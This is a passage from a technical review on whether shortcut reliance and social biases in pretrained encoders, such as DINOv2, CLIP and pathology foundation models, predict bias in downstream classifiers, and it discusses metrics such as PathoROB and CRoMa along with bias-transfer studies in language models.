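CLIP also trails DINOv2 on Waterbirds when the networks are the same size. Rammohan and colleagues' probe on OpenCLIP, an openly released version of CLIP, had a worst-group accuracy of 69.2%, compared with 89.3% for DINOv2. Both encoders were ViT-L models with 14-pixel patches.

*Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models* (2025) reports average test accuracy for four encoders on Waterbirds and Spawrious. Spawrious is a benchmark of dog breeds in which each breed's backgrounds change between training and testing.

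| Encoder | Waterbirds, average | Spawrious, average |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 95.5% | 78.1% |
| EVA-02 | 90.4% | 50.1% |
| CLIP | 86.0% | 50.4% |
| MoCo-v3 | 74.3% | 35.8% |

DINOv2 leads on both, but average accuracy is a poor measure of shortcut reliance on Waterbirds. Landbirds make up 77.8% of the standard test set, so a classifier that labeled every bird a landbird would score higher than the MoCo-v3 classifier.

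Changing the classification head can reverse the ranking of encoders. On the harder version of Spawrious, Rammohan and colleagues got 92.4% average accuracy from zero-shot OpenCLIP, which matches images to class names without downstream training. A probe on the same encoder scored only 50.6%, while a probe on a DINOv2 encoder of the same size scored 81.9%. Zero-shot OpenCLIP also beat every DINOv2 probe on MetaShift, with a worst-group accuracy of 88.8%, but reached only 46.9% on Waterbirds.

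The OpenCLIP encoder could therefore distinguish the dog breeds well. The probe did badly because it learned from biased downstream data, which the name-matching method never uses. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that large pretrained models varied in performance between datasets and sometimes did worse than methods starting from ImageNet weights.

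### Does the order survive fine-tuning?

Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, compared CLIP with SigLIP 2, a newer image-text encoder from Google, using linear probing alone and linear probing followed by fine-tuning. Both encoders were base-size vision transformers with 16-pixel patches. Zaazou and Thomas tested them on Waterbirds and on a gender classification task whose training images mostly showed women in kitchens and men on construction sites. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

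| Dataset and correlation | CLIP, probe | SigLIP 2, probe | CLIP, fine-tuned | SigLIP 2, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 95% | 61.6 | 67.4 | 72.6 | 70.3 |
| Waterbirds, 100% | 24.5 | 21.9 | 23.8 | 19.4 |
| Gender, 95% | 23.4 | 32.3 | 54.2 | 41.2 |
| Gender, 100% | 5.3 | 9.3 | 4.9 | 6.2 |

On both datasets at 95% correlation, SigLIP 2 did better with a linear probe and CLIP did better after fine-tuning. The differences were larger than the variation between runs. A ranking of frozen encoders can therefore be wrong for someone who plans to fine-tune them.

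At 100% correlation, with no minority examples to correct the classifier, the ranking stayed the same and fine-tuning didn't help. Zaazou and Thomas also placed the same birds on land and water backgrounds and measured how far the average representation moved, relative to the spread within each group. Fine-tuning on the fully correlated Waterbirds data increased this shift by about a quarter for both encoders. Worst-group accuracy barely reflected the change, falling by only 0.7 points for CLIP and 2.5 for SigLIP 2.

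These results cover only image-text encoders, so they don't show whether DINOv2 would keep its lead over CLIP or a supervised encoder on Waterbirds after fine-tuning. Starting fine-tuning from a randomly initialized head rather than a trained linear probe could also change the ranking.

*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) found that larger fine-tuned models generally had better worst-group accuracy, provided they were combined with suitable pretraining and class balancing. The benefit of size among the DINOv2 probes may therefore carry over to fine-tuning, but not under every training procedure.

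### Why a ranking does not identify a cause

OpenCLIP and DINOv2 differ in both training objective and training data. OpenCLIP was trained on about two billion captioned images, and DINOv2 on 142 million images without captions. DINOv2's lead on Waterbirds could come from the objective, the choice of images, or both. Models compared across families often also differ in size and patch width.

Zaazou and Thomas tested four CLIP models with the same objective and architecture but different pretraining data. On Waterbirds with a perfect correlation, the models' probes had worst-group accuracies between 19.6% and 22.3%, a difference within the variation between runs. But almost any probe does badly under a perfect correlation, so the pretraining data might still matter when the correlation is 95%.

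One proposed explanation for image-text encoders' trouble with backgrounds is that their representation of a scene is close to the sum of their representations of the object and the background. The cosine similarity between the scene's representation and this sum was 0.91 for SigLIP 2, 0.82 for CLIP and 0.66 for DINOv2. However, similarity will also be high if an encoder gives all images similar representations, so the measurement needs a comparison with unrelated objects and backgrounds. Higher similarity also didn't correspond to worse performance among the image-text encoders, since SigLIP 2 did better than CLIP with a probe at 95% correlation.

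Rammohan and colleagues compared two small transformers of the same design, both pretrained on ImageNet, to isolate the effect of the training objective more closely. DeiT learned from class labels, and the original DINO learned without them. On Waterbirds, 68.9% of DINO's attention fell within the box around the bird, compared with 39.4% of DeiT's. This suggests that the objective affects where an encoder attends, but attention is a poor measure of what a classifier relies on. Among the DINOv2 models, the share of attention on the bird fell from 82.0% in the smallest to 60.8% in the largest, while the probes' worst-group accuracy rose from 72.7% to 92.8%.

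Fitting the same probe to DeiT and DINO and then swapping the image backgrounds would show whether the pretraining objective changes how much a classifier relies on the background. It wouldn't show that the classifier inherited this reliance from a particular association in the pretraining data.

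## Comparing pathology backbones by hospital signature

Pathology allows a larger comparison, with as many as 20 encoders and a naturally occurring shortcut. Pathologists diagnose cancer from thin slices of tissue that are stained with dyes and mounted on glass in a laboratory. A scanner turns each slide into an image of a billion pixels or more, and software divides the image into small patches for an encoder to process. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) lists tissue processing, staining reagents and scanners as sources of image differences unrelated to the patient's disease. Together, these differences form a hospital signature.

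The signature becomes a shortcut when hospital and diagnosis are correlated, for example when one hospital contributed mostly malignant slides and another mostly benign ones. Public collections record both hospital and diagnosis, so researchers can choose training patches that make the correlation as strong or as weak as they like. Large-scale pretraining doesn't make encoders ignore the signature. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) tested several encoders on images from multiple scanners and found that the encoders still suffered from scanner bias.

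### The robustness index

To measure how far the signature shapes a representation, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, introduced the robustness index. For each patch, they find the 50 patches with the most similar representations. They then add up two counts over all patches and divide one by the other:

$$R = \frac{\text{neighbours with the same cancer type}}{\text{neighbours from the same hospital}}.$$

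Suppose the 50 neighbours of a breast cancer patch from hospital A are 30 breast cancer patches from A, 5 breast cancer patches from B, 10 colon cancer patches from A and 5 colon cancer patches from B. Then 35 neighbours share its cancer type and 40 share its hospital, so this patch alone would give an index of 35/40, or about 0.88.

De Jong and colleagues tested ten encoders on 2,000 patches from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), covering five cancer types and five medical centres. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.20. Its predecessor Virchow scored 0.93, UNI 0.88 and Phikon-v2 0.74. An encoder that scattered the patches at random would score about 1, because the dataset contains as many pairs of patches with the same cancer type as pairs from the same hospital.

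They then examined whether the signature leads to errors. They classified each patch by a vote among its nearest neighbours and, for misclassified patches, checked which hospitals the neighbours with the wrong label came from. The analysis covered only breast and colon cancer, because all five hospitals supplied both. If the hospital made no difference, about a fifth of the wrong-label neighbours would come from the patch's own hospital. The share was higher for every encoder, and for Phikon-v2 it exceeded 95% among the closest neighbours. Misclassified patches therefore tended to be matched with images of other cancers from the same hospital.

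A trained head could in principle avoid errors caused by the hospital signature by ignoring the directions that carry it. De Jong and colleagues found that logistic regression also made more mistakes on the patches that neighbour voting often misclassified because of the signature. But this is weaker evidence that the trained head relies on the signature, because a patch with little recognisable tissue would be hard for both methods.

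### Probes trained on a hospital shortcut

In *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on nine frozen encoders to tell tumour from normal tissue in lymph node slides from two Dutch hospitals. Every training set had 30,000 patches, split evenly between tumour and normal tissue and between the two hospitals. Hospital and label were unrelated in the first set, but in the last, every tumour patch came from one hospital and every normal patch from the other. The test set reversed that pairing.

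Accuracy fell from over 90% with the first training set to below 50% with the last. Because the test set reversed the correlation, a score below 50% means that the probe mostly classified patches by hospital. When the correlation is perfect, hospital and tumour predict the training labels equally well, so the intermediate sets are more informative. Accuracy had already dropped significantly when five sixths of the tumour patches came from one hospital, even though 5,000 training patches contradicted the shortcut.

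This fits the theory of linear probes. Kömen and colleagues found that the high-variance directions, which a probe favours, also separated the hospitals well.

In the same study, newer encoders such as UNI and Virchow generally carried stronger hospital signatures than older ones, yet tumour probes trained on them were slightly more robust. A linear probe's accuracy at identifying the hospital is therefore a poor guide to how much a tumour classifier will rely on the hospital signature, especially when that accuracy is close to 100% for every encoder.

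### PathoROB

Several of these researchers then joined de Jong and colleagues to build PathoROB, a public benchmark with about 100,000 patches, 28 tissue classes and 34 medical centres. According to BIFOLD, all 20 encoders tested had robustness deficits, and linear probes could identify a patch's source hospital with 88–98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital the classifier associated with healthy tissue.

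Larger encoders trained on more varied data did best, as did those trained on both images and text. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) reports that the index ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 across the 20 encoders and had a correlation of 0.69 with the amount of training data. But encoders trained on more data also tend to be larger, so this correlation doesn't show that more data would make a given encoder more robust.

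PathoROB's index has the same name as the earlier one but a different formula. It ignores neighbours that share both tissue type and hospital with the patch, and those that share neither, because their closeness could be due to either feature:

$$\text{PathoROB index} = \frac{\text{same tissue, other hospital}}{\text{same tissue, other hospital} + \text{other tissue, same hospital}}.$$

The breast cancer patch above has 5 neighbours with the same cancer from B and 10 with the other cancer from A, so its PathoROB index is 0.33. Another encoder might give the same patch 44 neighbours that share both features, 2 with the same cancer from B and 4 with the other cancer from A. The earlier index would then rise from 0.88 to 0.96, but PathoROB's would stay at 0.33. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

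### A margin for every patch

*A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) argues that PathoROB's index leaves out many patches. PathoROB uses the number of neighbours that best classifies tissue, which was 11 on Camelyon, its lymph node dataset. Most of a patch's 11 neighbours share both its tissue type and its hospital, so they don't count towards the index. Depending on the encoder, only 10–46% of patches had even one neighbour that counted, so the index scores different encoders on different patches.

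They also object that the index counts neighbours without considering their distance and gives no score for individual patches. However, when they weighted the neighbours by distance, the order of the encoders on Camelyon barely changed (rank correlation 0.99).

Their alternative, the cross-confounder robustness margin (CRoMa), searches as far as necessary to find five neighbours of each informative kind. Let $d_{\text{SO}}$ be a patch's average distance to the five nearest patches with the **s**ame tissue from an**o**ther hospital, and $d_{\text{OS}}$ its average distance to the five nearest with **o**ther tissue from the **s**ame hospital. Then

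$$\text{CRoMa} = \frac{d_{\text{OS}} - d_{\text{SO}}}{d_{\text{OS}} + d_{\text{SO}}}.$$

If the distances are 0.30 and 0.20, the margin is 0.20. A positive margin means tissue type matters more than hospital in the patch's surroundings, and a negative margin means the opposite.

On Camelyon, the median margin ranged from −0.44 for Hibou-L to 0.20 for Virchow2 and CONCH, and it was positive for 13 of the 20 encoders. Even so, 12.9% of Virchow2's patches and 22.5% of CONCH's had a margin of zero or less. The medians do not depend only on how well an encoder recognises tumours. A nearest-neighbour classifier identified tumour tissue with about 97% accuracy using any of four encoders, two versions of CONCH and two of Hibou, but their medians spanned almost the whole range.

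CRoMa adds little to the index for ranking encoders, since the two rankings had a correlation of 0.95 on Camelyon. Both also closely followed how accurately a nearest-neighbour classifier could identify the hospital. This is compatible with Kömen and colleagues' finding about newer encoders, because a linear probe can find even a faint signature, whereas a nearest-neighbour classifier does well only when the signature strongly affects the distances between patches.

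### Does the margin predict lost accuracy?

Grisi and colleagues tested whether the margin predicts how much a hospital shortcut degrades a linear probe's performance. Following PathoROB's procedure, they trained probes on datasets in which the association between hospital and tissue type ranged from none (Cramér's V of 0) to complete (V of 1). Every dataset had the same number of patches and the same overall share from each class and from each hospital. They tested each probe on balanced data from the same hospitals and repeated the procedure with 20 random samples.

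They measured the loss relative to the accuracy that a probe could lose. If $a(V)$ is its accuracy at association $V$, the normalised change is

$$g(V) = \frac{a(V) - a(0)}{a(0) - \text{chance}},$$

which they averaged over the range of $V$. Suppose that guessing gives 50%. A probe that drops from 60% to 50% has lost everything it had learned, so $g = -1$. One that drops from 95% to 79.2% has lost about a third, so $g = -0.35$. An ordinary percentage change would treat these two declines as equal, at about 17%.

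Encoders with higher median margins lost less accuracy. The table gives rank correlations across the 20 encoders, including results for probes tested on hospitals not used in training.

| Dataset | CRoMa, same hospitals | PathoROB index, same hospitals | CRoMa, new hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon (lymph nodes) | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| TCGA (four cancers) | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Tolkach-ESCA (oesophagus) | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

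The association is weaker for new hospitals because accuracy on them also depends on how well an encoder handles unfamiliar images. For Camelyon and TCGA, Grisi and colleagues computed the margins and the same-hospital accuracies from the same patches, which might strengthen the association. But for the oesophagus dataset they used different selections of patches for the two measures, and the correlation was just as high.

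A short calculation shows why the margin should predict what a probe does. Suppose that tissue type shifts the representation by a vector $d_t$ and hospital shifts it by $d_h$, that the two effects add up, and that patches don't vary in any other way. CRoMa uses cosine distance, which for vectors of equal length is proportional to the squared distance between them, so

$$\text{CRoMa} = \frac{\|d_t\|^2 - \|d_h\|^2}{\|d_t\|^2 + \|d_h\|^2}.$$

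CRoMa's numerator has the same form as the score that determined which text feature a probe would follow, so CRoMa is positive when a heavily penalised probe would follow tissue type rather than hospital. This match is only approximate because real patches vary in many other ways.

The test is good evidence that encoders differ in how strongly they lead a probe towards the hospital shortcut, because all the probes on each dataset were trained on the same patches. It is weaker evidence of inheritance, because it tests only the assisted route and the encoders differed in architecture, size and training method as well as in their signatures. Most of the encoders were also pretrained without diagnostic labels, so their signatures may come from visible differences between slides, even if hospital and disease were not associated in the pretraining data.

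Grisi and colleagues also tested a DINOv2 encoder pretrained on ordinary photographs, which can serve as a rough control. On Camelyon, a nearest-neighbour classifier identified the hospital from this encoder's representations with 91.2% accuracy, just below the lowest figure for any pathology encoder. The DINOv2 encoder's median margin of 0.05 was higher than those of 11 of the 20 pathology encoders. An encoder can thus pick up much of the hospital signature without pretraining on tissue, and pretraining on tissue can make the signature more or less dominant relative to the disease.

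The relationship was less consistent for encoders that represent a whole slide. Of four that Grisi and colleagues tested on prostate biopsies, only PRISM had a positive median margin (0.26). But MOOZY, whose median was slightly negative, lost slightly less accuracy than PRISM on slides from the same hospitals (6.5% against 7.8%).

### Fine-tuning encoders to reduce the signature

If a strong hospital signature causes probes to rely on it, weakening the signature should make them more robust. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned ten pathology encoders without diagnostic labels to make them less sensitive to differences in scanners and stains. They then froze the encoders and compared them with the originals. The table gives averages over the ten encoders.

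| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| PathoROB index | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Linear probes on patches (THUNDER benchmark) | 83.2 | 83.3 |
| Classifiers and survival models on whole slides (Patho-Bench) | 54.9 | 56.6 |
| Correlation between predicted and measured gene expression (HEST) | 0.398 | 0.411 |

The index rose for every encoder, with the largest increase for Phikon-v2, from 0.47 to 0.81. Downstream performance improved much less. Filiot and colleagues report an overall gain of 43%, but that figure is based on the encoders' rankings. Linear probes on patches improved for six encoders and got worse for four.

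Fine-tuning nevertheless changed Phikon-v2's representation substantially. Filiot and colleagues clustered the model's representations of Camelyon patches and measured how well the clusters matched hospital and tumour status, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Fine-tuning lowered agreement with hospital from 0.46 to 0.01 and raised agreement with tumour status from 0.00 to 0.67, although none of the five hospitals had appeared in the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, patches from three hospitals that used the same scanner model formed a single cloud, which suggests that much of the hospital signature comes from the scanner.

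But Filiot and colleagues did not train probes on data in which the hospital predicts the disease. Their results show that fine-tuning can weaken the signature without harming ordinary performance, but not that it makes a probe less reliant on the hospital. They acknowledge that the index does not directly measure robustness on downstream tasks. Running the test with rising correlations on each encoder before and after fine-tuning would test whether the probe becomes less reliant. The fine-tuned version would be a much closer control than another company's model, although fine-tuning may change more than the signature.

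### Correcting the representation instead

Kömen and colleagues normalised the colours of the patches before encoding them, then trained classifiers on data in which hospital and label were correlated. Normalisation improved accuracy when the training sets were skewed, but accuracy remained below 50% when the correlation was perfect. For most encoders, a linear probe could still identify the hospital from the normalised Camelyon patches with over 97% accuracy.

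In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) tested ComBat, which estimates how each hospital shifts and scales the representation and then reverses these changes. They trained two kinds of whole-slide classifier with six frozen encoders on four datasets, raising the association between hospital and diagnosis in five steps. They scored each combination of classifier, encoder and dataset by its average accuracy across all levels of association. ComBat lowered this score in 34 of the 48 combinations, and the average change across all 48 was a drop of 0.63 percentage points.

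ComBat's effect varied widely. It raised the score of one classifier built on CONCH by 7.8 points on lymph nodes, but lowered that of one built on the encoder KEEP by 8.5 points on breast cancer. The score also falls if the correction removes information about the disease, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier relies more on the hospital. Losing disease information is a particular risk when hospital and diagnosis are strongly correlated, because it is then hard to tell which of them caused a shift in the representation.

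Filiot and colleagues give another reason why such corrections may fall short. They measured how well one encoder matched images of the same tissue from different scanners, and the fine-tuned version reached a given level of matching about eight layers earlier than the original. Fine-tuning had changed how the encoder processed images throughout much of its depth, which a correction applied only to its output cannot do. This was not apparent from a plot of the encoder's representations, where changing the scanner seemed only to move all the patches in the same direction, a shift that would be easy to undo.

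### When the hospital carries clinical information

De Jong and colleagues point out that patient populations differ between medical centres, so the hospital may be correlated with real medical properties such as cancer risk. If so, the directions that carry the hospital signature probably overlap with those that carry information about disease, and removing the signature would also damage the information about disease. A classifier that uses the hospital might be more accurate at the hospitals that supplied its training data, but it would still fail at a new hospital whose slides resemble those of a centre with very different patients.

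The neighbourhood scores can't separate these cases because they treat everything associated with the hospital as a nuisance. CRoMa also requires a label for the feature in question, so it can't reveal a signature that nobody has recorded.

These scores also don't measure how much a classifier relies on the hospital signature. Ebbert and Della Corte compared seven encoders on nine prostate biopsy slides, testing for signatures of individual slides rather than hospitals. HistoEncoder had the strongest signature, identifying the slide with 90.3% accuracy, but it also had the highest accuracy, 59.7%, when grading tissue from slides left out of training. Virchow2 scored 81.0% and 47.2%. Nine slides are too few to rank the encoders, but the results show that a strong signature need not prevent good generalisation.

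The signature's effect also depends on the classifier. *Benchmarking histopathology foundation models in a multi-center dataset for skin cancer subtyping* (Meseguer, del Amor and Naranjo, 2025) compared eight encoders on slides from two Spanish hospitals. One classifier assigned each slide to the class with the most similar average representation, while another learned which patches to use. With the encoder GPFM, the first reached a balanced accuracy of 62.1% and the second 80.9%. Clustering by hospital explained 43% of the variation in accuracy between encoders for the first classifier and 35% for the second, but with only eight encoders that difference could easily be chance.

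A more direct test would be to scan the same tissue on different machines and check whether a trained classifier changes its diagnosis. SCORPION, one of the datasets that Filiot and colleagues used to study representations, already contains suitable images of 480 tissue samples, each scanned on five machines. This test would measure the classifier's reliance on the scanner, but not on differences in how hospitals cut and stain tissue.

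## Correlation studies: does bias measured before adaptation predict bias after it?

For pathology encoders, a score computed on the frozen representations predicted how much accuracy probes would lose because of a hospital shortcut, with rank correlations of about 0.9. Researchers have tried the same approach with social biases, such as a tendency to associate surgeons with men. They score pretrained models for bias, adapt each model to a task, score it again and correlate the two sets of scores. If the correlation were strong, a developer could pick a less biased model before adapting it.

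Most of this work tests the bias transfer hypothesis, which *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) defines as the theory that social biases learned in pretraining lead to harmful behaviour on specific tasks after fine-tuning.

Some studies correlate bias before and after adaptation across models, to test whether a more biased model produces a more biased classifier. Others correlate it across occupations within a single model, to test whether the jobs the model associates most with men before adaptation are the same ones afterwards. A high correlation across occupations is weak evidence of inheritance, because pretraining and fine-tuning data contain many of the same stereotypes. A network trained only on the fine-tuning data could show the same pattern.

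### How a real effect can disappear

Noise in either score lowers the correlation. If $R$ is the share of the variation in a score that reflects real differences between models, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\,\sqrt{R_{\text{before}}\,R_{\text{after}}}.$$

With a true correlation of 0.8 and scores that are half noise, the observed correlation is only 0.4.

Bias scores for language models seem noisy. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, scored ten models that differed only in their random seed. On StereoSet, a benchmark that checks how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to its opposite, the standard deviation between seeds was 0.84 percentage points. Five larger models trained on different mixtures of two text collections scored between 61.0% and 63.5%, with a standard deviation of about 1 point, so changing the data moved the score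 only slightly more than changing the seed did. Scores for single types of bias can be noisier. The CrowS-Pairs benchmark's score for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 points between seeds, while its overall score varied by 4.

An effect is also harder to detect when the models studied have similar levels of bias before adaptation. If the correlation across all models is 0.8, it falls to about 0.55 in a sample where bias before adaptation varies half as much, even though each point of that bias still has the same effect on bias after adaptation.

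The bias scores taken before and after adaptation may also measure different things. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) found only a limited correlation between two bias scores for the same pretrained models, before any adaptation. Given that result, there is little reason to expect a score based on word probabilities to predict false positives in a toxicity classifier.

As in the rankings of image encoders, differences in general ability can distort the results. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, better language models had higher bias scores. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (2025), a study of 131 CLIP models, reports correlations between bias and performance, often of 0.3 to 0.8.

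### Fine-tuned language models

Steed and colleagues fully fine-tuned RoBERTa, a masked language model (one that learns by filling in missing words), on two tasks. The first was predicting people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. The second was detecting toxic comments among nearly 130,000 from Wikipedia discussion pages.

For the biographies, they measured bias before fine-tuning by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to "she" and "he" in sentences such as "she is a nurse". After fine-tuning, they compared how often the classifier correctly identified the occupation in women's and men's biographies, inferring gender from the original pronouns. For the comments, they first measured how negative the model's completions were for sentences about groups such as gay people or Muslims. After fine-tuning, they measured how often the classifier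 flagged harmless comments mentioning those groups.

The scores before and after fine-tuning correlated at 0.43 across 28 occupations and 0.59 across the identity terms. To find out whether pretraining was responsible, Steed and colleagues changed the model before fine-tuning by adding random noise to its word embeddings, removing a "bias direction" from the embeddings, or replacing all the pretrained weights with random ones.

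These changes made little difference on the biographies. Even without pretraining, the classifier's gender gaps correlated at 0.93 with those of the pretrained version. Removing the bias direction lowered the bias score, but the classifier still recognised male surgeons 1.3 times as often as female ones. On the comments, adding noise or skipping pretraining modestly reduced the typical bias but not the largest biases. The version without pretraining is a poor comparison there, since its accuracy was 67.4%, against 94.3% with pretraining.

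They also ran a regression to compare the effects of pretraining bias and fine-tuning data. A 10% increase in the share of women among an occupation's biographies was associated with a 6.5% increase in the ratio of women's to men's accuracy. A drop in the pretrained model's bias score as large as the one debiasing produced for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that ratio. For the comments, a large increase in negative completions about a group was associated with 3.7% more false positives, and a 10% increase in toxic mentions of the group was associated with 6.3% more.

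The regression probably understates the role of pretraining. The bias score is noisy because it depends on a few sentence templates, and noise in a predictor shrinks its estimated effect. The share of women in the biographies is known exactly, but it probably also reflects stereotypes in the pretraining text, so some of its estimated effect may belong to pretraining. A classifier without any pretraining reached almost the same gender gaps, which is stronger evidence about the role of pretraining than the regression.

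Pretraining did matter when the fine-tuning data contained no mentions of a group. When Steed and colleagues deleted every mention of the identity terms from the comments, the pretrained classifier's pattern of false positives hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.93 with the original pattern. Without pretraining, the correlation was 0.09. The pretrained classifier labelled the single word "gay" as toxic, probably because people often use it as an insult online. The persistent pattern is carry-over from pretraining, although a network without pretraining is only a rough control.

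Balancing the numbers of men and women in each occupation also did little, and the resulting gender gaps had a correlation of 0.94 with those before balancing. The biographies still contained other words that reveal gender. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated the experiments with BERT and mostly got the same results. But when they also deleted the 75 common words closest to "he" and "she" in BERT's representation, bias fell for every occupation. This supports the view that most of the gender bias came from the biographies.

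### Reducing bias before fine-tuning

Jin, Barbieri and colleagues had reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020). They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one task while reducing its bias, then replaced the head and fine-tuned it on a second task without further bias reduction. For hate speech, they penalised the model whenever deleting a word such as "Muslim" changed its prediction. The control model went through the same two rounds of fine-tuning without the penalty.

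After training first on posts from the social network Gab and then on posts from a white supremacist forum, the control wrongly flagged 23.0% of harmless newspaper sentences that mentioned a group, while the model trained with the penalty flagged 18.8%. With the datasets in the reverse order, the control flagged 33.3% and the model trained with the penalty flagged 24.7%, although the control's rate varied by about 10 points between runs.

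There were exceptions. Training on the forum posts together with a second dataset, to reduce two kinds of bias at once, did not reliably reduce bias against groups. In another test, the model was trained first to predict occupations and then to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences was 9.3 points with bias reduction and 10.5 without it, but only 8.0 when the first task was skipped. The first task had evidently added gender bias that remained after the second.

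Jin and colleagues suggest that the improvement lasts because the penalty reduced both the influence of group words on the prediction and the gradient of that influence with respect to the encoder's weights. The first updates of the second round therefore changed the influence very little, and it stayed small throughout training.

The two studies probably disagree because they used different interventions. Jin and colleagues changed how the encoder used group words in a classification task, then tested the encoder on a similar task with the same kind of measure. Steed and colleagues removed a direction from the word embeddings, but fine-tuning could have recovered the same information from what was left.

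Freezing the encoder preserved the improvement better than full fine-tuning in only one direction, though it should have done so in both. In the transfer from the forum to Gab, the frozen version flagged 15.6% of the harmless sentences and the fully fine-tuned version flagged 24.7%. From Gab to the forum, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%. Jin and colleagues suspect that a frozen encoder leaves the classifier with only simple, spurious cues. They didn't freeze the control encoder too, so we don't know how much of the error was inherited.

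In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025), Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues also intervened on the pretrained model. They retrained three language models to give "women" and "men" similar probabilities as answers to questions such as who has difficulty repaying a loan. In Llama 3.1, this reduced the difference between the two probabilities from 0.56 to 0.06. They then used each model to predict people's income, employment or credit risk from short descriptions that included their sex.

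Of 27 measures of the gap between men and women, 24 improved with a frozen model and logistic regression, and 23 improved with LoRA fine-tuning, but most improvements were small. The fine-tuned Llama model's rate of predicting a high income was 30.8 percentage points higher for men than for women before the intervention and 30.3 points higher after it. One would expect such a small change if most of the gap came from the downstream data, in which men earn more.

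Arzaghi and colleagues compared the retrained models with the originals, which had no additional training. A control model retrained for the same amount of time on neutral questions would show whether the improvements came specifically from reducing the bias.

### Prompted models

People often adapt language models without training them, by writing instructions or examples in the prompt. Because the weights don't change, one would expect a closer link between bias before and after adaptation.

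Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues tested this on four models from the Llama, Falcon and Mistral families in *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models* (2024). Each test sentence mentioned two occupations and a pronoun, and the model had to identify which person the pronoun referred to. For each occupation, they measured how much more often the model chose it when the pronoun was male than when it was female. They applied this measure to the model's ordinary next-word predictions and to its answers to multiple-choice prompts.

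The correlation across occupations was at least 0.94 in every model, and it stayed at 0.92 or above with prompts to answer fairly or like a misogynist. The size of the bias could still change. In the largest Llama model, multiple-choice prompts cut the average bias from 22.0% to 9.9%, while the correlation was 0.94. A high correlation means only that the pattern across occupations stayed the same, since halving the bias for every occupation would leave the correlation at exactly 1.

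The link can stay close even when adaptation changes the weights, as instruction tuning does. *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same team, compared two base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. It used the same sentences and the same measure for both versions, which Steed and colleagues did not, and this probably explains much of the difference from their 0.43.

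Sivakumar and colleagues also tested question answering, where the correlation varied by category, from at least 0.42 for nationality to at least 0.99 for socioeconomic status. When the prompt asserted the opposite stereotypes (for example, that all drummers are women), the correlation reversed to −0.62 in the smaller Llama model but stayed at 0.87 in Falcon. Sivakumar and colleagues make no claim about cause. A useful check would be to correlate one model's bias before prompting with a different model's bias afterwards. If that correlation were also above 0.9, their result would mostly reflect stereotypes that all these models share.

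The link was also strong for image-text models used without retraining. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* (Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues, 2025) reports an average rank correlation of 0.83 between two scores over 114 analyses. The first score measures how much closer a photograph of a person lies to positive words than to negative ones in the model's representation. The second measures the positivity of the words the model retrieves for that photograph. Because the model retrieves the closest words, both scores depend on the same distances, and some of the agreement is built in.

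Some biases are set mainly in pretraining, but others appear during later training. Yahia and colleagues found that stereotypes emerge early in pretraining and stay largely stable through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* found that models tuned from the same pretrained model have more similar cognitive biases than models tuned on the same instruction data. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports the opposite for a model's tendency to change its answer because of a hint in the prompt. In four of five model families, this almost never happened before alignment tuning. For one model with published intermediate stages, the share of known answers that such a hint changed rose from 5.3% to 57.7% after the first stage of tuning, an increase that testing the base model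 would not have predicted.

### Ten CLIP models with the same language model

In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) compared bias before and after adaptation across CLIP models. They measured bias in 29 models and chose ten with similar general accuracy (60–65%) but different levels of bias. They connected each one to the language model Phi-3 to make a system that can answer questions about pictures and write captions. They kept CLIP and Phi-3 frozen and trained only the connector, a small two-layer network that translates CLIP's representation into a form Phi-3 can use. They used the same training data and settings for all ten.

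Most of the 28 rank correlations between bias before and after adaptation were weak, and the strongest was 0.61, with a p-value of 0.06. They covered several measures of bias and attributes such as gender and skin tone. For example, when a CLIP model did better on lighter-skinned people, the system built on it did not reliably answer questions about them more accurately.

With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant. A test would be significant only about 40% of the time if the true correlation were 0.6, and less than 20% of the time if it were 0.4. Detecting a correlation of 0.4 reliably would require nearly 50 models. But if the true correlation were 0.6 in all 28 tests, about 12 should have been significant, and none was. The tests use the same ten models, so they are not independent. Even so, a consistently strong correlation is unlikely,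 though a modest one remains possible.

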